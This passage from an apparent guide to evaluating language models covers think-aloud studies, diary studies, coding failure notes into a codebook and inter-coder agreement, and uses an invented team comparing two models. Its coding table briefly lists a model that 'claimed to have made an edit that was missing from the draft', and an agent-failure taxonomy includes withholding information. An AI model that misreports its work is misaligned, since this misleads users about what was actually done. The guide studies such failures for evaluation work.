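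The researchers analysed which activities occurred and in what order, but not how long each took, because the participants were thinking aloud. This avoided one source of error, but the comparison between 38% and 83% has other problems. Developers chose their own approach and worked on different issues. One said they trusted the agent with a whole issue only if the issue was self-contained, so the choice of approach may have depended on how difficult the work was.

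The researchers ran no significance tests and warned against generalising from so few people. They worked for the same company as the participants, which was promoting AI products, and had told participants to try to use the agent for everything. The success rates describe an agent from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to how well current agents perform.

People's reactions are more useful for planning a test. The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked for it to. One developer was pleased that it had anticipated what they wanted, while another had to reject the extra changes and write a new prompt. A log of the agent's actions would show unrequested changes in both cases, but not whether the developer wanted them.

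Richards and colleagues studied 27 professionals and students using the chat version of GitHub Copilot in spring 2025. Participants thought aloud while programming for up to 40 minutes, then filled in a survey and gave a 25-minute interview. The researchers also saved the chat logs and collected telemetry, an automatic record of actions such as opening and changing files.

From the prompts, they identified five patterns of use:

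- finding the right place in the code
- handing over a whole task
- working through a task step by step
- requesting small, specific changes
- asking for explanations

They used the commentary and interviews to identify ten needs behind these patterns, including control, understanding and saving effort.

Combining the sources helped explain what had gone wrong. Some participants asked Copilot in plain words to search their files but left out the command that gave it access to the whole project. The chat log shows the missing command and the unhelpful reply. One participant said the reply was not what they had expected, which shows that they had thought the request would work.

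In the interviews, two participants also had opposite reactions to Copilot's explanations of each changed line. One liked them, while the other wanted a quick answer and found them cluttered. An average rating would have hidden this disagreement.

The study's links between patterns of use and personal characteristics are less certain. They come from many correlations in a small sample, with no correction for multiple comparisons, and only nine participants attempted the last task. Richards and colleagues call the study exploratory and do not claim to have shown causation.

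### How many participants are enough?

The best-known answer is five, an estimate based on a 1993 model by Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer. Suppose that each participant has the same chance, p, of revealing a particular problem, independently of the others. The chance that one participant misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n participants all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore:

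1 − (1 − p)^n

In Nielsen and Landauer's data, the probability p that a single participant reveals a given problem averaged 0.31. At that value, the chance that at least one of five participants reveals the problem is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%. If p is only 0.10, the chance with five participants is 41%, and it takes 18 participants to reach 84%.

Using an average p also overstates how many problems five participants are likely to find. Suppose half the problems are obvious, with a p of 0.52, and half are subtle, with a p of 0.10. The average is still 0.31, but five participants would be expected to find 97% of the obvious problems and 41% of the subtle ones, or 69% overall.

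With a language model, p depends on how likely the failure is to occur during the session and how likely someone is to notice it. Suppose B drops an instruction in one conversation out of five, and the participant or researcher notices half of these lapses. Then p is 0.10 for a participant who holds one conversation. After five such participants, the team would more likely than not have no evidence of the problem.

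Faulkner (2003) tested the rule in *Beyond the Five-User Assumption* by drawing random groups from 60 people who had all used the same software. Groups of five found about 85% of the known problems on average, but some found nearly all and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. A team that runs only one group of five can't tell how many problems it missed.

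Nielsen defended small tests partly because designers could run several of them and fix the product in between. This argument is weaker for a team choosing between models, because the team can revise its own instructions but usually can't fix the model. The right number of participants also depends on the test's purpose. Richards and colleagues wanted to understand people's needs, and they stopped finding new categories only after participant 17.

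More participants won't help much if the person watching misses the problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, reviewed 11 studies in which several evaluators used the same method to assess the same system. They measured agreement between two evaluators as the share of problems on their combined list that both had found. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies, and both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed. In one study, four evaluators analysed the same recorded think-aloud sessions and found 93 problems between them. Only 20% of these appeared on all four evaluators' lists, while 46% appeared on just one.

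The briefing-note team should therefore have two people watch each recording and list the problems separately before discussing them. An agreement statistic can summarise how much their lists differ, but they still need to go back to the recording to settle each difference, because a problem on only one list could be a false alarm or something the other person missed.

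## Diary studies of models in daily use

In a diary study, participants record their use of a model over days or weeks of normal work. This can reveal faults too rare to appear in a think-aloud session, which covers about an hour, and changes in users' trust in the model, which may take weeks.

Suppose a model drops an instruction in one conversation out of fifty. A tester who holds five conversations in a session has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. If the six members of the briefing-note team each hold two conversations a day for four working weeks, the chance of at least one lapse in their 240 conversations is over 99%, though someone still has to notice it and write it down.

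Other faults appear only when someone compares one day with another. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients in China kept diaries for four weeks about using language models for health questions. On day 3, one patient complained that the model couldn't remember the previous day's question and that "its advice today often contradicts what it gave yesterday". Another wrote in her 25th entry that she had first seen the model as a machine reciting rules, and now felt she was chatting with an old friend. With a diary, researchers can check such a recollection against the first entries, which they can't do with a single interview.

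Diaries also record workarounds. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ten people who each used several models. One participant asked casual questions in ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep them out of a work history. Another pasted Claude's answers into ChatGPT to start a debate between the two. Both habits change the text that the model receives, but few testers would include either in a test plan.

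People also use models for things that nobody thought to test. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) collected three weeks of diaries from developers at a large software company, some of whom were using GitHub Copilot for the first time. Developers very often used models to look things up instead of searching the web, a use they had hardly mentioned in a survey beforehand.

### When to write, for how long, and what to record

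Pyo and colleagues asked participants to write an entry every time they used a model. People then write while the details are fresh, and if they comply, the researcher can compare the number of failures with the number of uses. This schedule also takes the most work, so busy people will skip entries. An entry at a fixed time, such as the end of the working day, is easier to keep up, but by evening most people have forgotten the dull conversations.

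A third option, which psychologists call experience sampling, is to signal participants at random moments and ask what they are doing. Participants can't pick the moments, so their answers give a fairer picture of ordinary use. But few signals will arrive during a rare failure. A team with a saved chat history can adapt this by having software pick one of the day's conversations at random for the tester to review. The briefing-note team could combine this review with a very short entry for every conversation.

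The right length for a diary study depends on how often the behaviour being studied can occur. If each tester has only one or two long conversations a week, four days will produce a handful of them. Pyo and colleagues acknowledge that their four-day study was too short to show how people react to a major new release or to a model getting worse. Butler and colleagues suspect that even three weeks was too short for developers to become proficient, and cite research in which users of a similar tool took about 11 weeks to report improvements.

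Cao and colleagues asked patients for a link to each conversation or a screenshot of it, but analysed what patients wrote about the conversations and did not examine the conversations themselves in detail, which they list as a limitation. When a patient complains that a model has forgotten something, the complaint alone doesn't show whether the model lost track or the patient had opened a new chat. The briefing-note team wants to know whether B drops instructions, so it has to make transcripts compulsory. The team should agree beforehand who may read the transcripts and what to remove from them, because real briefing notes may contain confidential material.

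Reminders keep participants writing diary entries. Butler and colleagues sent a message at the end of every working day. In the health study, one researcher monitored submissions and contacted anyone who had missed more than three days in a row. Patients also had to write "No consultation today" when they had nothing to report, so the researchers could tell a day without health questions from a forgotten entry.

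Cao and colleagues ended with a 30- to 90-minute interview in which they showed patients particular entries and asked about them. The entries serve the same purpose as the recording replayed after a think-aloud session.

Here is a short form for the briefing-note team, with one invented entry:

| Field | Tester 4's entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation and entry times | November 24, 2026, 14:10; entry written at 14:40 |
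| Model | B, by the morning's coin flip |
| Task | Update a note on school transport with new figures |
| Length | 16 turns |
| Instructions meant to last | Under 300 words; no recommendations |
| What happened | The draft at turn 15 added a recommendation |
| What the tester did about it | Deleted it by hand without telling B |
| Could the tester use the draft? | After a small edit |
| Minutes spent, including repairs | 25 |
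| Trust in B for the next long note, 0 to 10 | 6 |
| Transcript | D4-017 |

The tester deleted the recommendation outside the chat, so the transcript contains no complaint or correction. Without the diary entry, a reader who hadn't memorised the early instructions might think the conversation had succeeded.

A coin flip chooses the model because people left to choose for themselves don't give every model the same work. If Tester 4 saved the difficult notes for A, B would look better than it is, and even careful recording wouldn't reveal why.

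### Three diaries of daily use

Patients wrote 587 entries in the health diaries, between 8 and 28 each. Of the entries, 478 concerned only language models, 80 concerned both models and clinicians, and 29 concerned only clinicians. Patients used models to decide whether to see a doctor, to prepare for the appointment and to make sense of it afterwards. One patient, whose doctor had recommended a treatment, read in the model's response that more than one round could do harm. She decided to stop after one and later confirmed with the doctor that she could. More than half the entries mentioned emotional support, which a test of medical accuracy would not have measured.

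Cao and colleagues started with 42 people. Seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded another ten because their entries were consistently too brief or had little to do with their health. Those exclusions may have been necessary for the analysis, but people who got little out of the models would also have had little to write. The remaining diaries probably make models look more important than they were to the original 42. Cao and colleagues warn that people who already favoured such tools may also have been more likely to join.

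Pyo and colleagues collected 129 diary entries in four days and asked participants to explain each choice of model. All ten participants had a main model and turned to others for checking, polishing or special tasks. Four used the same main model at work and at home, three used theirs only for work, and three had a different one for each.

Their reasons often had little to do with how well the models were currently performing. Three participants were still following a first impression. One of them had settled on Claude for writing because ChatGPT once seemed to be "just showing off with fancy words". Others followed experts on social media or considered the cost. Some stayed with a model because it already had their background and they didn't want to explain it again.

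Three participants sometimes blamed their own prompts when a reply was poor. This can skew failure counts, because a tester who thinks "I should have asked more clearly" may not record a failure, while one who already distrusts B may record the same reply as proof. The team's form therefore has testers record what happened, not whose fault it was.

The participants probably did not log every use. Their 129 entries come to about three per person per day, yet one participant described very heavy use that cost over ten dollars a day. Some entries may have covered several uses. The reasons participants gave are still informative, but the entries are a poor measure of how often people used each model.

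In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users of AI models in South Korea agreed to avoid them for four working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. On a form, they recorded the prompt they had wanted to enter, how hard the task was, how stressful it was to go without the model, and how they would manage instead.

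Participants missed help with revising messages in English, looking up equipment, organising information and writing code. Web searches now seemed laborious, and asking a colleague felt like imposing. Some accepted lower-quality work or put tasks off until the study ended. But participants also reported understanding their work better when they had to do the reasoning themselves, and some felt the results were more their own.

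The advantage of this design for a team choosing test tasks is that people write down each prompt before any model has answered it, so a very good or bad reply can't influence which prompts they record. The team could later give the same prompts to both models A and B.

Oh and colleagues required at least five diary entries a day, and ten people produced exactly 200 over four days, an average of five per person per day. Seven of the ten had said they normally used a model more than 15 times a day, so the total probably reflects the quota more than the number of urges to use a model. The study may also have missed the work that depended most on AI, since one participant said they would not have taken part if they had had a coding assignment that week.

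### Weaknesses of diaries and how to correct for them

Skipped entries are the most obvious problem. In Butler and colleagues' study, participants submitted from 1 to 18 entries over the three weeks, averaging about eight. If testers skip entries when they are busy, the diary will miss the conversations in which they had the least patience with the model. Comparing the entries with the application's log can remedy this. If the log shows 40 conversations with B and the diary covers 25, someone should read a random sample of the other 15 to see whether lapses are more or less common there.

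People also over-report memorable events. A tester will remember the draft that named the wrong minister and forget the twenty that were fine. Asking for an entry after every conversation helps, and so does the random daily review, because it includes conversations the tester would not have mentioned. The form should record when the tester wrote each entry, so that readers can be more cautious about one written three days late.

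Keeping a diary can change the behaviour it records. Cao and colleagues gave patients a list of available models and examples of suitable questions, and paid them $1.50 for each entry that reported a consultation but nothing for days without one. Three patients each used eight different models. They might have done so anyway, but a flat daily payment would have removed one reason to consult more. Butler and colleagues collected six weeks of usage data from before the diaries began, which gives a baseline. The briefing-note team could use a similar baseline to check whether its conversations became longer or more frequent once the diary started.

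The log's form will also make testers look harder for broken instructions. A log can't correct for that, but the effect should be similar for A and B if testers fill in the same form for both.

Heavy users can dominate the counts. Suppose Tester 1 writes 60 entries, 12 of which report a lapse, and the other five testers write 12 entries each, with three lapses in total. The pooled rate is 15 out of 120, or 12.5%, but the average of the six testers' individual rates is 7.5%. The second figure describes the typical tester better, and the gap shows that Tester 1's experience is unusual. Entries by one person also tend to resemble each other, so 60 from Tester 1 provide less information than 60 from six people.

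### What people cannot report

A log can show that a conversation took place and how long it was, but not how the work would have gone without the model, which people are bad at judging for themselves.

In Butler and colleagues' study, developers who had just started using Copilot came to like AI coding tools more and find them more useful, but their trust in the tools did not change significantly. The company's records of code changes, pull requests and development time also showed no significant effect. This is only weak evidence that Copilot made no difference, because about a quarter of the people given access said they had never used it, and about a quarter of the comparison group had tried AI tools anyway. Still, the developers' enthusiasm can't replace measuring their output.

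*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest demonstration, a METR trial in which sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, as METR's later study did, but the developers first estimated how long the task would take with and without AI.

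Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The measured times were also self-reported. Developers logged how long they had spent on each task, and the researchers could check screen recordings. The developers predicted task times reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the times they later logged. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task because a developer does each task only once. A diary should therefore ask how many minutes a task took, not how many AI saved.

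The slowdown result is now dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in the first half of 2025. They worked on large projects they already knew well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time against extending the result to small or unfamiliar projects.

METR began the later study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and 4% less time among new recruits. METR trusts neither figure. Developers held back some tasks, and some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others did something else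 while agents ran in the background, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks developers probably benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, adjusted for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose values that favoured a large effect, to see how much of the speed-up selection might be hiding, so the 20% is not a best guess.

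Asking people directly is easier, but their estimates can be unreliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

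Logs also don't record how long a task would have taken without AI. In another study, METR (2026) had a language model estimate this for tasks in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The staff no longer had to guess, but the estimates were still for work that nobody had done without AI.

The briefing-note team has an easier question, because it wants to compare B with A, not with having no model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Participants did not have to give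 up AI and could not hold back a favourite task. However, the result covers a single task that the researchers chose, whereas a diary can turn up tasks that they would never have thought of.

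## Turning notes on failures into coded categories

The briefing-note team's 12 sessions produced 24 failure notes, written by six people in their own words. One reads "318 words by turn 11, limit was 200", and another reads "named two hospitals". The team can't count how often each kind of failure occurred until it decides which notes describe the same kind. Social scientists call this coding, which means reading material and attaching short labels, or codes, to the passages that matter.

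### Where the steps come from

Most of the procedure comes from grounded theory, a research method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in a 1967 book. They wanted to draw categories from their material rather than from a theory they already held. *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965) had already described the central technique. Before coding an incident, the analyst compares it with earlier incidents in the same category. In Glaser's example, a study of how nurses respond to dying patients, the category "social loss" held remarks about what the patient's family or society would lose, such as "He was so young". Comparing these remarks showed that nurses kept revising their view of a patient as they learned more.

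After coding three or four incidents in a category, analysts start having ideas about it that distract them from the next incident. Glaser's second rule is to stop coding and write the ideas down in a memo. In a failure log, memos are the place for questions such as whether a request for more detail cancels a word limit.

Glaser did not expect two analysts working separately on the same data to reach the same result, and he meant the method to suggest hypotheses, not test them. Once further examples of a category add nothing new, he tells the analyst to stop coding them. That saves a theorist a lot of time, but a team that wants to count failures has to code every one, because otherwise the counts are meaningless.

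Strauss and Juliet Corbin later developed his own version of the method, which separates open coding from axial coding. In open coding, people write notes on the material without setting categories in advance. In axial coding, they group those notes into named categories.

### Reading transcripts and writing notes

*Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025; procedure last revised September 1, 2026) adapts these steps for people who build products on language models. Someone who knows the subject reads at least 30 transcripts from a varied pool of about 100 and writes free notes on whatever went wrong. A language model then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The notes are grouped into categories, the person counts the failures in each, and the reading continues until new transcripts stop adding or changing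 categories.

Husain and Shankar (2026) explain in *How many examples do I need for an eval?* that the first 30 stay manual because early suggestions from a model can bias the reader. The model may also miss failures that depend on knowing the product and its users. The numbers come from experience, not from an experiment. In a longer guide, *AI Evals*, Husain warns of "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

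Every way of picking transcripts misses something. A small random batch will miss rare failures. Picking conversations that users complained about misses the failures they didn't report, and a model trained to flag failures tends to flag the kinds it was trained on. *AI Evals* therefore recommends keeping some random transcripts in every batch. *Codebook & Team Coding*, a university lab's guide, recommends starting with a few transcripts that are as different from each other as possible, so that the first codes have to fit varied material. The briefing-note team has only 60 conversations and should read them all, including those that produced no note.

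Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed rubric before this reading, because people working through a checklist overlook problems that aren't on it. They also want readers to note problems that aren't the model's fault and to work out the causes later. This suits the briefing-note team, which doesn't know whether B's application trims long conversations.

Husain and Shankar's advice to beginners to note only the first failure in each transcript suits the team less well. They give it with good reason, since an agent that opens the wrong file at step 3 may make ten more mistakes, all of which it would have avoided by opening the right one. But instructions tend to get dropped late. If B copies a figure wrongly at turn 3 and breaks the word limit at turn 11, a first-failure log will contain only the copying error. The team would miss the failure it is most worried about, and miss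 it more often for whichever model makes more early mistakes. Husain and Shankar also allow readers to note every independent failure where feasible, which it is with 60 conversations.

### Grouping the notes

Suppose two members of the invented team code the failures from notes and transcripts that omit the models' names. The note about 318 words concerns length and the note about hospitals concerns content, but in both conversations a draft broke an instruction that earlier drafts had followed. A third note describes a draft with bullet points, which the user had banned. From the note alone, this could be the same failure, but the coders check the transcript and find bullet points in every draft. They put it in a separate category because the model never followed that instruction, so the length of the conversation can't explain the lapse.

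By the end, the 24 notes fall into seven categories.

| Category | What happened | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped instruction | A later draft broke an instruction that an earlier draft followed | 10 |
| Unsupported claim | The draft contained a claim that was not in the source document | 5 |
| Lost content | A revision removed material that the user had not asked to remove | 4 |
| Instruction never followed | Every draft broke the instruction | 2 |
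| Wrong figure | The model miscopied a number from the source | 1 |
| Change reported but not made | The model claimed to have made an edit that was missing from the draft | 1 |
| Draft cut off | The reply ended mid-sentence | 1 |

Dropped instructions are the most common failure in the table by a wide margin, but the charter told testers to look for them. With a charter about accuracy, the same six people might have found more unsupported claims. The table doesn't split the notes by model because the testers did not test A and B equally hard.

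*AI Evals* says that a language model can propose a first grouping once a person has coded 30 to 50 transcripts, but that somebody has to check it. In one of the guide's examples, a model puts "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together under "login issues", although the first is about stability and the second about speed. With only 24 notes, the team can group them by hand faster than it could check a model's grouping.

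### Writing the codebook

A category name is too short to guide a second coder. MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues, in *Team Based Qualitative Analysis*, give each codebook entry six parts: the code, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and examples. One or two people draft the codes, the whole team reviews them, and then at least two people code the same text to check that the definitions work. Here is the invented team's entry for its largest category:

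| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Dropped instruction |
| Brief definition | A later draft breaks a lasting instruction that an earlier draft followed. |
| Full definition | The user gives an instruction meant to cover all later drafts. At least one draft follows it. A later draft breaks it, although the user has not withdrawn or changed it. Count each instruction once per conversation, however many drafts break it. Judge the first reply to each message and log retries separately. |
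| When to use | Limits on length, format, tone or content, and instructions to keep something in. For word limits, use only if the draft is more than 10% over. |
| When not to use | No draft ever followed the instruction (use "instruction never followed"). A later request conflicts with the instruction. The draft lost material that the user never asked to keep (use "lost content"). |
| Examples to include | S04-2: limit of 200 words at turn 1, 318 words at turn 11. S04-4: "don't name individual hospitals" at turn 2, two named at turn 10. |
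| Example to exclude | S04-5: limit of 200 words at turn 1, request for more detail on costs at turn 8, next draft 260 words. |

The team used the excluded example to settle the question that Tester 1 left open in session 4, deciding that someone who asks for more detail should expect a longer draft. Under that rule, B dropped an instruction in two of the session's five conversations, fewer than the three or more Tester 1 had predicted. Another team could reasonably decide the opposite, as long as its coders apply the same rule to both models.

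The code also describes what a reader can see in the transcript, whereas "forgetting" would imply an explanation that nobody has checked.

### How one research team built a taxonomy

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used these steps on a much larger scale to find out why multi-agent systems often do little better than a single agent. In these systems, several AI agents take different roles, such as programmer and reviewer, and work on a task by exchanging messages. The researchers called their list of failures MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy).

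Six experts read 150 transcripts from five systems working on programming and mathematics problems. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They wrote open notes, compared new failures with earlier ones, kept memos, and stopped when further reading produced no new kinds of failure. They used this work to draft a list of failure modes with definitions.

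They then checked whether different people would apply the list the same way. Three experts independently labelled the same five transcripts, chosen at random from the original collection, and met to resolve their disagreements. Afterwards they reworded definitions and added, merged or removed failure modes. They did this three times, with 15 transcripts in all, and the discussions alone took about ten hours. Agreement in the final rounds averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

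The finished list has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- System design: breaking the task's requirements, breaking the rules of a role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not recognising when to stop
- Misalignment between agents: restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning
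- Checking the work: stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly

Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some labelled examples to o1, an OpenAI model. Its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, and Cemri and colleagues used it to label 1,642 transcripts from seven systems. Repeated steps were the most common failure at 15.7%, followed by actions that didn't match the agent's reasoning at 13.2%. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, rather than the proportion of transcripts that contained each one. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or models of a similar age, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

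The 0.88 also needs some care, because it rests on at most 15 transcripts and the three people who labelled them had already spent hours settling their differences over the definitions. It shows that experts can learn to apply the list consistently, but not that a newcomer could do so from the written definitions. Cemri and colleagues later had people label transcripts from two systems that weren't used to build the list, and agreement was 0.79. This result is lower but more reassuring, because the transcripts were new.

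MAST also shows how hard it is to code causes. When an agent lacks some information, the transcript can look much the same whether another agent withheld it, the agent ignored it, or the system lost part of the conversation. A dropped word limit could also fit two of the 14 modes, breaking the task's requirements or losing the conversation history. Researchers who can inspect the system may be able to tell which occurred, but the briefing-note team can't because it sees only a web application.

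### Standards that change while people grade

A codebook keeps changing as people use it, partly because their idea of a good output changes. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine practitioners who were setting up automatic checks for a model tasked with picking out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to write criteria, mark outputs as good or bad, and see how well the automatic checks matched their marks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but kept changing those criteria as they graded, a pattern the researchers named criteria drift.

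Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, required the extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one exception, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades, but one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades.

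The sample was small, and the participants had answered a Twitter post about this problem. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports similar trouble among people who graded a chatbot's answers over several rounds. They confused correctness with depth and relevance with consistency, and they did not necessarily become more accurate as they grew more familiar with the criteria.

Some drift in coders' standards comes from learning. Nobody can write a criterion for a failure they haven't imagined, which is a good reason to delay writing the rubric. Relaxing a standard because the model keeps missing it is more worrying, since the standard then moves towards whatever the model does. Drift can ruin a comparison between two models if coders read all of one model's transcripts before any of the other's, because they will judge the first model by their early standard and the second by their later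 one. Shuffling the transcripts spreads the drift over both models.

After changing a definition, coders apply the new version to everything they have already coded, which reduces inconsistency between earlier and later records. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that checks earlier records for each new pattern while a person annotates. Glaser advised against recoding in large studies because a few missed examples would hardly change the theory, but they would change a count of failures.

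In the invented case, the coders first had eight notes under "dropped instruction" and six under "lost content". Late in the work, they found a conversation in which the user had said at turn 1 to keep a section on costs in every draft, and a revision removed it. They decided this was a dropped instruction and added "instructions to keep something in" to the codebook. They then checked the earlier notes and found a second case like it. They moved both from "lost content" to "dropped instruction", which changed the counts to ten and four. The coders also had to reread the conversations that had no notes, because a new definition can turn an apparent success into a failure. They found no new failures, so the total stayed at 24.

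Recoding holds every transcript to the same standard, but that standard may still be a bad one. It also came from these 60 conversations, so it may fit them better than others. The team should settle the codebook before collecting the conversations that will test its suspicion about B.

### One expert or several coders

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend a single coder with expert knowledge of the subject, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. They call this person a "benevolent dictator". A single coder applies a consistent standard and doesn't need meetings to settle disagreements. If a team thinks it needs five experts to judge a single conversation, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad.

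They accept that large organisations, or products used in several cultures, may need more coders. In that case the coders should label the same transcripts independently, work out which part of the rubric caused each disagreement, rewrite it and relabel the affected transcripts. An expert settles any remaining disagreements and records the reason.

The argument for using several coders is that their disagreements contain information. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that reducing many ratings to the most common one makes a near tie look the same as a near consensus. With only one expert, nobody knows whether the case was close. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* notes that two people can also read the same rubric differently or overlook different things. A lone coder has no colleague to catch an oversight. The evaluators who watched the same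 think-aloud recordings also produced different lists.

Having one expert code the notes makes sense when that person's judgement is the standard the product has to meet, as with a lawyer who must sign every document. The briefing-note team has no such person. Tester 1 knows the most about B's lapses but distrusted B from the start, and would bring that expectation into the categories. Two other people should code the notes separately and ask a third to settle their disagreements, which adds little work for 24 notes.

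### When to stop reading

Researchers often claim saturation without showing it. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) quotes a complaint that saturation is "evident mainly by declaration", and offers a calculation for interview studies. The researcher counts the distinct themes in the first four, five or six interviews, then divides the number of new themes in the next two or three by that count. If the result is above a threshold chosen beforehand, either 5% or zero, the researcher moves the second group forward by one interview and calculates again. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes an older rule, in which the researcher analyses a first batch of perhaps ten interviews and then continues until, say, three in a row add nothing new.

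Suppose the briefing-note team had used the calculation on its 12 sessions, with a base of four sessions and a window of two. The first four sessions produced four categories. Session 5 added a fifth and session 6 added none, so the share of new information was 25%. Session 7 added none either, which brought the share for sessions 6 and 7 to zero, so the team would have stopped there and missed the two categories that came from sessions 9 and 12. Three of the seven categories rest on a single note each, which also suggests that further sessions would produce more categories.

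These rules are good at showing that the common categories have appeared. Guest and colleagues describe a study of 60 interviews in which the first six contained 70% of the 114 themes and the first 12 contained 92%. Rare themes take longer to appear, and a rare failure can still be the one that matters most. If one person in ten would mention a theme, a researcher needs a random sample of 29 people to have an 80% chance of seeing it at least twice.

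A better check uses material that wasn't used to build the categories. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) did this with a taxonomy of failures in agents that write research reports. Five language models did the open coding, which produced 51 concepts, and after three rounds of checking by three experts there were 14 categories. The team then coded 36 records from two agents it had left out and found no new categories. This is stronger evidence than running out of new categories in a fixed collection, which eventually happens with any collection. Still, a random sample of 36 records would miss a failure that occurs in 2% of records about half the time. The team had also given the models a starting list of concepts, partly from MAST, which may have steered them towards familiar failures.

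### What a failure log leaves out

A log of failed runs doesn't show which errors also occur in successful ones. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a taxonomy from 3,211 debates between AI agents that had ended in a wrong answer. They then labelled errors in 500 debates that had ended correctly, using a procedure that hid the outcome, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the successful and the failed debates, while sticking to a wrong framing of the question appeared in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures. From the failed debates alone, both would have looked like reasons for failure, but only the wrong framing was more common in failed debates than in successful ones.

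*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) similarly argues that, in scoring in general, people have to compare outputs with different scores to find out which criteria separate good from bad. For the briefing-note team, this means also coding the conversations that ended in a usable note. A model may drop an instruction, follow it again after a reminder and still produce a good final draft. A log of only bad notes would not record the dropped instruction or the minute the user lost.

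The log also lacks a denominator. Ten dropped instructions could be many or few, depending on how many instructions the models had to keep and for how long. If the 60 conversations contained 180 lasting instructions, the models dropped one in 18. If testers gave B four instructions per conversation and A two, B had twice as many chances to fail. The session sheets already list every conversation, but for each one the log should also include the number of lasting instructions and the number of turns that followed them.

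It also doesn't contain failures that nobody noticed. Rereading all 60 transcripts against the codebook will catch some of them. It won't show how much each one matters, because a count gives naming a hospital the same weight as running 30 words over the limit.

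## Checking coder agreement and extending the codes to many transcripts

The two people who wrote the invented team's codebook discussed the hard cases as they went, so they now apply it in much the same way, but someone who has only the written definitions may apply it differently. To find out, two other team members read all 60 conversations, with the models' names removed, and decide whether each one contains a dropped instruction.

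They have to do this separately. Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching page, warns that an agreement figure means something only if the coders finish a set before they discuss it. These are the invented results:

| | Coder 2 marks it | Coder 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 marks it | 8 | 3 |
| Coder 1 doesn't | 1 | 48 |

### Why 93% agreement can mean little

The coders agree on 56 of the 60 conversations, or 93%. But most of the conversations contain no dropped instruction, so two people can agree on most of them even if both are bad at spotting one. Someone who marked no dropped instructions at all would still agree with Coder 2 on 51 conversations, or 85%.

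Percent agreement becomes more misleading as failures get rarer. If two coders each marked just one of the 60 conversations as a failure, but chose different ones, they would agree on 58 of the 60, or 97%, without agreeing on any failure.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e. As *Beyond kappa* explains, p_e is how often the coders would match if each kept marking conversations at their usual rate but their decisions were unrelated. The formula is:

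κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
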